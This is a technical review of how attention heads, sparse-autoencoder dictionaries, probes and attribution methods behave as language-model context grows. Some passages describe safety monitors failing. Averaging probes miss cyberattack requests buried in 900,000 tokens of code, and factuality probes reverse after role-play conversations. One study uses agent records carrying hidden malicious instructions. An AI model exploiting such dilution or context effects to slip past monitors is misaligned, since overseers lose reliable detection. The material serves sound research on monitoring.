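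Masking the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores, about 5% of the total, brought every tested model's needle score below 50, while masking random heads had a much weaker effect. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. When some of the retrieval heads were masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park, and when all of them were masked, the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge.

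The heads also matter outside this artificial test. In Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, masking them lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Masking also hurt performance when the model reasoned step by step, but not when it answered directly from what it had learned in training.

The same heads persisted through context extension. The retrieval scores of heads in Llama 2 7B and its 80,000-token version had a correlation above 0.8, as did those in other base models and their fine-tuned variants. The correlation between unrelated model families was below 0.1. Extension therefore seems to make existing heads work at longer range rather than create new ones. This supports applying findings about a base model to its extended version.

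It is weaker evidence that findings carry over from short prompts to long ones, because even the shortest test had 1,000 tokens, about 70 times the length of the mango sentence. Averaging over all lengths also hides any difference between a head's behaviour at 1,000 tokens and at 50,000.

The scoring rule is also limited because it depends only on which token has the largest weight, not on how large that weight is. In the first dilution example, the target always has the largest weight, so the head would get a perfect score at every length. But its weight on the target would fall from 0.89 to 0.0015, and it would copy almost nothing.

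When a model failed to find the needle with no heads masked, the retrieval heads often attended to the wrong passage or to the first token. A retrieval head that finds no match can therefore look inactive. Researchers who test it on a fourteen-token sentence with nothing to retrieve could easily dismiss it as unimportant.

### How fixed the set of retrieval heads is

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) later questioned whether a model has one fixed set of retrieval heads. They applied the same copying rule separately to each generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were active per token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. Many of the active heads changed from one token to the next.

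They compared the active heads with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.35. Jaccard similarity is the number of heads that two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. When they expanded the fixed set from 20 to 100 heads, the similarity fell to 0.12, which they take as evidence that the active heads don't simply come from a somewhat larger pool.

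The active heads vary from token to token, but nearly all of them belong to the same tenth of the model's heads. If all 13 active heads were among the top 100, the similarity would still be only 0.13, because the fixed set is so much larger. A similarity of 0.12 therefore means that about 95% of the active heads were among the top 100. By the same reasoning, at least 7 of the 13 were among the top 20.

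Masking the heads active at each token damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of top-ranked heads. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero once the researchers masked 20 active heads, even though other top-ranked heads then became active. This comparison favours the active heads, since the researchers chose them for attending to the right answer at that moment. It still shows that a short list of heads with high average scores can omit heads that matter for a particular word.

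The copying rule also excludes heads that find relevant text without repeating it. *DySCO* (2026) uses an alternative called QRHead, which ranks heads by how much attention goes from the question to the relevant context in realistic tasks. A head can therefore be a retrieval head by one definition and not by the other.

### Which heads attend far back

Wu et al. and Lin et al. both measured copying. In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang et al. (2026) instead measured how far back each of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads attends, at context lengths from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. The heads that attended furthest back at one length also tended to do so at the others.

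They also found that a head's weights partly predict its range. For each head, they multiplied the query and key matrices together and computed the effective rank of the result, which is low if a few directions dominate how queries match keys. Heads with a low effective rank tended to attend further back. This measure doesn't depend on the prompt, which supports the idea that range is a lasting property of a head.

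Average attention distance is a coarse measure. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token has a long average distance without retrieving anything. Two heads can also have the same average when one attends to a single distant token and the other spreads its attention over the whole text.

In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers restricted key-value heads, a few at a time, to the first 128 and latest 256 tokens, and asked the model to find a passkey in 32,000 tokens of text. Accuracy collapsed when they started with the heads of lowest effective rank and barely changed when they started with those of highest rank. The researchers could therefore identify causally important heads from the weights, but they showed this in a different model from the one with the stable distance patterns, and at only one context length.

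Measurements of a larger model also suggest stability. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a full-attention version of LongCat-Flash-Lite, with 69 billion parameters, on 20 texts of 8,192 tokens. Beyond about 5,000 tokens, the sink and a window of recent tokens together received a steady 83% of attention. If attention were even, their share would have kept falling as the text grew. The model evidently learned to give most distant tokens very low scores, so the equal-score formula overstates dilution.

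The figure is an average over all heads, and the texts were short by current standards. It is also weak evidence about the heads that retrieve from far back, because these could change completely within the remaining 17% without affecting the average much.

The same caution applies to another of the study's results. Neighbouring layers shared 57% of their most-attended tokens, and reusing one layer's selection in the next covered 93% of the attention there. The 93% may be weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because sinks and recent tokens probably account for most of it. If both selections included them, they would supply 83 of the 93 percentage points, and the reused selection would cover about 10 of the 17 points that go to the rest of the text.

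### More entities, different mechanisms

Evidence for change comes from tasks in which the model has to track which things go together, such as each person and their food in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Earlier studies used two or three such pairs and concluded that models find the answer by its place in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that this explanation fails as the list grows.

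Researchers used activation patching with pairs of prompts that separate three possible mechanisms. One prompt says "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The other says "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the first prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

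| Mechanism | What the copied state identifies | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann, the person in the question | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie, the food to retrieve | Pie |

With 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism determined Gemma 2 2B's answers when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% of them when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and most of the rest were from groups near the position that the copied state indicated. Nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

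Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's answer probabilities from the three mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all three combined scored 0.95. The positional mechanism alone, which is the explanation from short lists, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by assigning equal probability to every entity.

A longer list also makes the prompt longer, so as a control they padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with neutral sentences until each prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, which shows that the number of entities caused most of the change. This fits the dilution example, in which a few similar names did more damage than a lot of filler.

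Distance also had an effect once there was enough filler. The researchers kept the number of groups fixed and put up to 500 tokens between neighbouring groups, for a total of about 10,000. In Gemma 2 2B, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. Almost no usable positional information remained in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

This last result may be partly specific to Gemma 2. The longest prompts exceeded its 8K context limit, and its local layers couldn't attend to the first half of a list that long. A model with full attention and a longer limit might have kept more of the information.

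The experiments also don't show which heads changed, because the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at one token position, which combines the output of many heads. One set of heads could carry all three kinds of information, or each mechanism could have its own heads. These mechanisms differ from the positional and symbolic heads described earlier, because "position" here means a clause's place in the list, not a number of tokens.

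### Heads that do more than their names suggest

A head's role can also seem to change because the original description was too narrow. Luger and colleagues took heads described in earlier studies of Claude Haiku 3.5 and examined them on a broad sample of text. One head was known for measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the parts of words and years that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpret" and "ability", or "1" and "776". This second behaviour is unrelated to line width, and the original task would never have revealed it.

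Another head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think it finds content that the model is about to mention again, such as the next speaker in a dialogue or the right label for a sentence's sentiment. The original description was correct but covered only one case of this behaviour.

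A third head was harder to describe. In 185 test sentences that listed five cities as being in one country when one of them was not, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The head was much less consistent in ordinary text, and some of the examples had nothing to do with places. A clear result on controlled sentences can therefore identify a real mechanism that explains only part of what a head does.

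Luger and colleagues varied the content of the text but not its length, so their results are not direct evidence about long context. But a long document usually contains more kinds of content than a single sentence. A head that only copies names in the mango sentence may also process dates, quotations and code in a long report. They also analyzed one pair of tokens at a time, so their method can't detect dilution, which depends on all the competing tokens.

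### Distance, distractors and variety

A long context can differ from a short one in at least three ways: the relevant token may be further away, more tokens may compete with it for attention, and the text may contain more kinds of content. Most of the studies changed more than one of these at once.

| Study | What varied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Distance and amount of unrelated text | Averages identified a small set of copying heads, which persisted after extension |
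| Yang, Shang and colleagues | Distance and amount of text | The same heads tended to attend far back |
| Zan and colleagues | Position within 8,192 tokens | The share going to sinks and recent text levelled off |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, equal lengths | Number of similar entities | The positional mechanism weakened |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, added filler | Distance and amount of unrelated text | The lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one blurred |
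| Luger and colleagues | Variety of content | Heads turned out to have other or broader functions |

Most of the evidence that heads keep their roles comes from adding unrelated text, while the clearest evidence that their roles change comes from adding similar entities or different content, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. A head can reliably find an unusual sentence about a sandwich among 50,000 unrelated tokens but be unreliable at picking out the twelfth of 20 similar people.

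The two studies also concern different parts of a head's work. Wu and colleagues measured copying, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied the information that determines what the model retrieves. The same heads could go on copying whatever their queries select, even if the queries come to depend more on Ann's name and less on her place in the list. Luger and colleagues' answer-selection head works much like this, always copying what it attends to, though many different features can determine where it attends. If this is typical, short prompts are a better guide to what a head copies than to what determines where it attends.

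Even if a head's attention pattern stayed the same at long context, its causal role could change. Dilution could shrink the head's output, later layers could stop using it, or other heads could start supplying the same information. In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads attended strongly to the right name, but backup heads made up for most of the effect of removing them, which an attention map would not have shown.

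Attention can also understate a head's importance. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, text outside the sink and the recent window received only 17% of attention, but any direct retrieval from distant text depends on that share. The ablations by Wu and colleagues and by Yang, Shang and colleagues show that certain heads are necessary for retrieval in long texts. But neither group compared the effect of removing the same head in a short prompt and in a long one while keeping the number of competing names fixed. There is therefore much stronger evidence that models reuse the same heads than that those heads contribute as much at 50,000 tokens as at 14.

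## Features, probes and representations as the context grows

The information a head copies may change in a long text, even if the head keeps copying the same kind of token. Researchers usually read that information with a sparse autoencoder, whose features act as a dictionary for a layer's activations, or with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. They fit either tool to a sample of text, often a short one, and then assume it works the same way on other text.

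The simplest probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the activation $x$ at one token, where training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose a researcher trains this probe on short sentences like the mango example to detect whether a name belongs to the person giving something. In a novel, the activations may take values unlike any in those sentences, which would make the score unreliable. The model may also use the direction $w$ for something else. If the researcher combines the scores of all the tokens into a verdict on the whole text, the verdict can also be wrong simply because there are many more scores to combine.

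### Dictionary error in longer texts

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B, covering every layer, with each training document cut to 1,024 tokens. To test the dictionaries on longer text, they used 166 documents from a long-context benchmark, each cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data. The average number of active features rose from 50 to 55.

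That number can vary because a feature counts as active whenever it passes a threshold, which He and colleagues set so that 50 features were active on average in the training text. Allowing more features to be active normally lowers the error. Here both the number of active features and the error rose, so the dictionaries fit the long documents worse. The difference is small, and the decline levelled off at around 8,192 tokens, but the test also ended there, at a sixteenth of Llama 3.1's context limit.

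Length may not explain the whole 12%, because the kind of text also changed. The training data included web pages, code, books and other text, while the test used benchmark documents. Measuring the error on the same 1,024 tokens with and without 7,168 preceding tokens from the same source would isolate the effect of length.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, avoided this problem by measuring the error at each position within one kind of text. They used dictionaries for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error started close to zero and rose steeply over the first few tokens, then behaved differently in different parts of the layer:

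| Part of the layer | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is almost flat after about 100 tokens |
| MLP output | Peaks at around the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

Lieberum and colleagues suspect that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly process local patterns such as common word sequences.

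All fourteen tokens of the mango sentence fall in or near the steep part of these curves. A dictionary for attention outputs or the residual stream can therefore look more accurate on a typical circuit-study prompt than it is on an ordinary page of text. The same may be true of the transcoders used to build attribution graphs. Going from a paragraph to a page seems to affect accuracy much less, at least for attention outputs.

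### Evaluation lengths and attention windows

None of the dictionary evaluations comes close to the longest contexts that current models accept.

| Model | Dictionaries | Longest text evaluated | Local window | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | He and colleagues | 8,192 | None | 128K |
| Gemma 2 | Lieberum and colleagues | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8K |
| Gemma 3 | McDougall and colleagues | 1,024 | 512 or 1,024 | Up to 128K |

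*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), in the last row, released dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models and evaluated them on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Sequences of this length fit within the window in Gemma 2 and in the Gemma 3 models with a 1,024-token window, so the local layers work exactly as they would with full attention. In the Gemma 3 models with a 512-token window, the window excluded some earlier tokens for positions in the second half of each sequence. But the published error figures are averages over all positions, so they can't show whether the dictionaries did worse there.

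A local layer in Gemma 3 12B combines at most 1,024 tokens, while a global layer may combine 100,000, so the local layer's attention output is less likely to keep changing as the text grows. If dictionary error rises at long context, it will probably rise most in the attention outputs of the global layers. Anyone could test this with the released dictionaries, for example by comparing their error at layer 4, which is local, and layer 5, which is global.

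Average reconstruction error doesn't show whether features keep their meanings, because a dictionary could reconstruct an activation well while a feature labelled "first name" responds to something else. The average can also depend heavily on a few unusual tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traced extremely large activations mostly to the first token of a text, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how such activations distort the measurements. In one layer, the error was 0.23 over all tokens but 20.8 over the content tokens alone, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. With a size cutoff that removed 0.8% of the data, the two figures were 0.33 and 0.34.

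The first token can distort comparisons between text lengths. It makes up a much larger share of a 128-token text than of an 8,192-token one, so an average that includes it can change with length even if the dictionary works equally well on every other token. He and colleagues left the start token out of training, and Lieberum and colleagues left it out of their error measurements as well, which removes the most obvious source of this distortion.

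### Probes on nearly a million tokens

The largest effect of length appears in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts and conversations. For the long test, they added code from public repositories to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones were built in a similar way, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

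The results depended mostly on how a probe combined information from different tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

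The plain average fails on long prompts because the other tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. If 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 4.5 in a 100-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention-weighted average gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but it uses softmax, so its scores are diluted in the same way as an attention head's output. Kramár and colleagues describe this probe as triggering too often on long inputs, but in their own results it raised no false alarms and missed most of the attacks.

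MultiMax replaces the average with a maximum. If $y_j$ is token $j$'s activation after a small network has processed it, and $v_h$ is a learned vector for each of the probe's $H$ heads, the score is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h \cdot y_j.$$

Adding harmless text can't lower a maximum score, but it gives more chances for a harmless token to score highly by accident. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Two other versions of MultiMax caused false alarms on 44% and 82% of the long harmless prompts. The probe in the last row of the table averages over ten neighbouring tokens before it takes the maximum, so a single token has less influence. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments.

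These results are more encouraging about the activations than about the first two probes. The last probe in the table was also trained only on short inputs, yet it found 97% of the attacks in the long prompts. The tokens of a harmful request must therefore have kept activations that a probe trained on short text could recognise. This was guaranteed for requests at the very start of a prompt, because the causal mask prevents the code that follows from changing their activations. But the probe could hardly have found 97% of the attacks if it had failed on the other two placements, unless these were rare.

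Gemini's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't check how closely its attention resembles Gemma's. The surrounding code also didn't affect whether the request was harmful. A long conversation in which the purpose of a request gradually becomes clear would be a different kind of test.

### When the context gives words new meanings

A long text can also change what the model's activations represent. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by walking from neighbour to neighbour on the grid. The model could learn which words were neighbours only from their order in the list.

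At several context lengths, they averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and measured how similar the neighbours had become. If $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 when words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, the measure is

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2.$$

A low value means that neighbouring words have similar activations. The value fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, the words formed a recognisable grid. The value would also be low if all the words had the same activation, but the plots and a second analysis with standardised activations ruled this out.

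The change was larger in later layers. In an experiment with words arranged on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected of two fruits. By about layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. A probe for fruit trained on ordinary text might therefore work in one layer and fail in another, though Park and colleagues didn't test any probes or dictionaries.

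Old meanings can remain alongside new ones. Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The two strongest directions still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, but the model learned to follow the scrambled order. Here, a probe for the ordinary order could keep giving correct readings while missing the order the model was using for its predictions.

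Later evidence suggests that such changes don't always last. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task and found that activations generally matched the hidden structure better as the context grew, but with some combinations of model and structure, the match appeared early and then deteriorated. Measurements at a single context length could therefore be misleading about other lengths.

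### Factuality directions that reverse during a conversation

Something similar happens in conversations, which are less artificial than word grids. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction that separates true answers from false ones still does so as a conversation continues. Most of the experiments used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B.

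They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a linear probe to tell which answers were true. To summarise how well the probe separates them, they added up the differences between its scores for the true and the false answer:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big[\phi(q, a^{+}) - \phi(q, a^{-})\big],$$

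where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a^{+}$ the true answer to question $q$ and $a^{-}$ the false one. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are the other way round, it subtracts 5. A negative total means that the probe has the answers backwards.

The first test was a game in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers, and two examples follow. After these few exchanges, the margin was negative. The margin for a probe of ethical and unethical answers was also negative, and both results appeared again in Qwen3 14B.

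Perhaps the first probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so it had to find a direction that worked for both. Then they had the model read two longer conversations. In one, a user and a language model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

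On questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative in both cases. On general questions, including basic science, it stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | Correct without a conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
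| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The second row shows that the distinction between general and conversation-specific questions isn't sharp. Lampinen and colleagues count questions such as "Are you a large language model?" as general, but a conversation in which the model claims to be a god clearly affects them.

The model's answers changed too, so the probe may still have been tracking something real, such as which answer fits the role the model is playing. But "factual" is the wrong label for it. A monitor that treated a high score as a sign of truth would have approved false statements about chakras just when the model had begun to make them.

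Several further experiments support this explanation. The model hadn't written either conversation, but repeating the consciousness conversation with the model's own replies gave similar results. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the margin went back and forth as each side spoke. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The reversals were also fairly consistent across layers, starting about a third of the way through the model, where the probe begins to work.

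The effect was somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B and nearly absent in the 4B model, so tests on small models could miss it. The 4B model may use context less.

Changing activations can be as unreliable as reading them. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" when they added it to the activations before the answer. After the chakra conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked roughly as expected, so success in one long context doesn't guarantee success in another.

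The study used only a few conversations, most of them deliberately strange, and they may not resemble an ordinary session with a coding assistant. The probes also read activations after an answer was already in the text, so they can't show what caused the model to give that answer.

### Separating length from content

The length of a conversation is probably not what causes the reversals, although they happen as it goes on. The opposite-day prompt has fewer than 80 words. In the argument between two copies, the margin rose and fell even though the context only grew. Lampinen and colleagues also extended the chakra conversation with one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and the margin on chakra questions moved part of the way back. One of the stories came from a request for ten pages, so it was probably much longer than the opposite-day prompt, yet it had very little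 effect.

The averaging probes failed almost entirely because the inputs were long. The code around a harmful request didn't change the request's meaning, and probes that combined the tokens differently detected most of the attacks without any training on long text.

Park and colleagues' grids fall between the two. The activations reorganise only when the context is long enough and shows which words belong together. Larger grids need more context, and the amount rises roughly as a power of the grid's width. The reorganisation therefore probably depends on how much evidence the text contains for the new arrangement. Thousands of tokens about something else would presumably leave the representation of "apple" unchanged, though Park and colleagues didn't run that control.

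Researchers can use short prompts to study many failures caused by what a prompt says, as long as the prompts include role-play, false premises or redefined words. Studying failures caused by length requires long inputs, but the filler can be neutral. A coding agent's history combines both problems because it contains thousands of irrelevant lines, as well as instructions and file contents that change what later words refer to. A probe that passes a test with neutral filler could still fail on such a history.

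### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training on long inputs cut the share of long attacks that an attention-weighted Gemini probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. However, the activations were too large to fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The probe that takes the highest ten-token average performed nearly as well without that expense. For dictionaries, He and colleagues suggest a small amount of fine-tuning on longer sequences but haven't tested it.

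Broader training data did less to prevent reversals. Lampinen and colleagues' second probe was trained on data that included opposite-day examples, and it still failed in the two conversations. They also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent answers to yes-or-no questions. It often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

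Another approach is to train a dictionary on activations averaged over one speaker's whole turn in a conversation, as Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) do in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. Averaging removes most of the detail about individual words but keeps topic and style. The dictionary needs to be trained on the averages because an ordinary one reconstructed them with more than three times the error.

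Der and colleagues trained their dictionary on chats with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tried it on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example. In a financial document of 26,920 tokens, it detected macroeconomic features that the researchers did not get by adding up an ordinary dictionary's features over all tokens. This is promising, but the evidence at that length consists of worked examples without scores.

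On ordinary chat turns, an AI judge usually preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of the whole turn. But when the judge used them to pick the right text out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary features ranked by their highest activation. A single harmful sentence in a 27,000-token document would presumably almost disappear from the average, as it did in the averaging probes. Turn-averaged features are therefore better for finding out what a long text is about than for finding one passage in it.

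Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let each feature carry over from one token to the next. If $a_t$ is a feature's new activation at token $t$, its running value is

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t,$$

where training sets a separate $\lambda$ for each feature. Features with a low $\lambda$ follow the current token, while those with a high $\lambda$ change slowly. The slow ones tended to track the subject of the text.

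Luo and colleagues tested the method on records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page. They ran the records through a second model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained probes on its features at the end of the suspicious passage. They then applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later. Probes on ordinary features worked best at the passage, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on. The slowest 1% of the persistent features kept a clearer signal.

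Part of that signal may come from the dictionary's own memory, because the formula preserves old activations whether or not the model still represents them. Luo and colleagues think the model also keeps reactivating the same features. In a separate test, they added a direction built from the slow features to the model's activations, and this changed the model's judgement about whether an attack had occurred. The test doesn't show how much of the remembered signal was still in the model.

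The memory is also short compared with a long context. Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens and capped $\lambda$ at 0.999, so a feature's running value halves within about 693 tokens unless the feature activates again. After 10,000 tokens without reactivation, less than 0.005% of the original value would remain.

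## Attribution methods applied to long prompts

Dictionaries and probes describe what a model represents at particular tokens. Explaining an answer also requires connecting those representations across the text, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the length of the text. Some researchers therefore remove most of the connections before tracing the rest, while others attribute the answer to passages of the prompt instead of to model components.

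### The size of an attribution graph

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. If its transcoders have 50 active features per layer and token, an attribution graph for a 20-token prompt has 26 × 50 × 20 = 26,000 feature nodes, and one for a 10,000-token prompt has 13 million.

The number of possible edges grows roughly as the square of the length. A feature can influence only features in later layers, at the same position or a later one, so $n$ tokens allow

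$$\frac{26 \times 25}{2} \times 50^2 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

edges. That is 171 million for 20 tokens and 41 trillion for 10,000, which would take 81 TB to store at two bytes each. Sliding windows rule out few of them, because an edge can pass through any attention layer between the two features, and one global layer is enough to cover any distance.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one feature. The full graph for a 10,000-token prompt therefore takes 13 million passes, compared with 26,000 for a 20-token prompt. A researcher can save most of this work by starting at the output and following only the strongest edges. If the answer depends on one sentence, the relevant graph may be small even when the prompt is long. But this shortcut can easily miss an influence spread over thousands of weak edges. Pruning the 10,000-token graph by the usual factor of ten would still leave 1.3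 million nodes.

### Why a head attends to one token among thousands

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed and add up the effects of different heads, so they don't show why a head attended to a particular token or which heads contributed to an edge. A reader can often guess why a head attended to "Mary" in a short sentence, but in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, why the head attended to one token rather than another may be most of what needs explaining.

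In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover both gaps. Suppose a sparse autoencoder expresses the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors $v_f$ multiplied by their activations $z_f$, plus a bias and an error. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ then splits into pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{f,\,g} z_f(i)\,z_g(j)\; v_f W_Q W_K^{\top} v_g^{\top} \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or error}.$$

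Each term combines one feature at the query position with one at the key position, and a researcher can sort the terms by size. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the attention scores of selected heads. Claude Haiku 3.5 then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads, probably because other heads had been compensating.

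To find which heads carry an edge from feature $f$ at position $j$ to feature $g$ at position $i$, they compute a loading for each head $h$:

$$a^{h}_{ij}\; z_f(j)\, z_g(i)\; v_f W_V^h W_O^h v_g^{\top}.$$

This works only if each edge passes through a single attention layer, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore place an autoencoder at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the prompt being studied.

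A longer prompt makes the method's limits more serious. It explains a score, but a head's attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. The list of feature pairs for a target token could be identical in a short text and a long one, even if dilution had removed nearly all of the target's weight in the long one. Comparing two tokens is easier, because

$$\log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im},$$

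so a researcher can subtract one token's list from the other's to see why the head preferred "Mary" to "John". Doing this for every competitor is expensive. With 50 active features at each position, one pair of tokens has 2,500 feature pairs, and one query with 10,000 keys has 25 million for each head. The method can reveal inhibitory effects at other positions, but so far only through manual inspection.

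RoPE also complicates attribution, because its rotations can make the same two features contribute differently to an attention score when they are 10 tokens apart than when they are 50,000 apart. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this effect and leave open how a head would choose the most recently mentioned of several aunts. In a multiple-choice example, they also couldn't trace where the "correct answer" features got their information, because the explanation ended at error terms. Dictionary errors could hide more at long context. All the published examples are short, so they don't show how often the leading feature pairs would explain a choice among thousands of tokens.

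### Training a model to use fewer connections

If most attention connections are unnecessary, training might remove them. Draye and colleagues give every pair of tokens in every head an on-off gate, which opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate sets the pair's attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error below a limit. For OLMo-7B, the limit was 2.29, and the original model's error was 2.25.

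The resulting GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and the resulting OLMo 0.44%. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. In the sparse GPT-2's attribution graphs, each edge depended on 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer pairs of tokens. Working out which heads carried the edges of one graph took minutes instead of hours.

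The sparse GPT-2 also stopped using the first token as an attention sink after its early layers, which matches the earlier evidence that gates can replace sinks.

The test closest to long context used Llama 3.2 1B at 8,192 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary version and a sparse version on five billion tokens each. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its connections.

| Test | Ordinary version | Sparse version |
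|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Passkey retrieval | 92.5% | 92.2% |

Retrieval therefore survived, but 0.4% is still a large number of connections at this length. If it is a share of the pairs that the causal mask allows, an average head keeps about 134,000 connections, or 16 per token. The same calculation gives about one per token for OLMo, trained on 512-token sequences, and less than 0.1 for GPT-2, trained on 64-token sequences. The models differ in other ways, so length may not be the only cause. Even so, two circuits that keep the same small percentage of connections may not be equally easy to read.

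The sparse model also may not explain the original one. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 on the indirect object task and a year-comparison task, and found an overlap of 40% to 50%. Individual attention connections overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers don't regard this as a failure, since the training is meant to reorganise the computation into something simpler.

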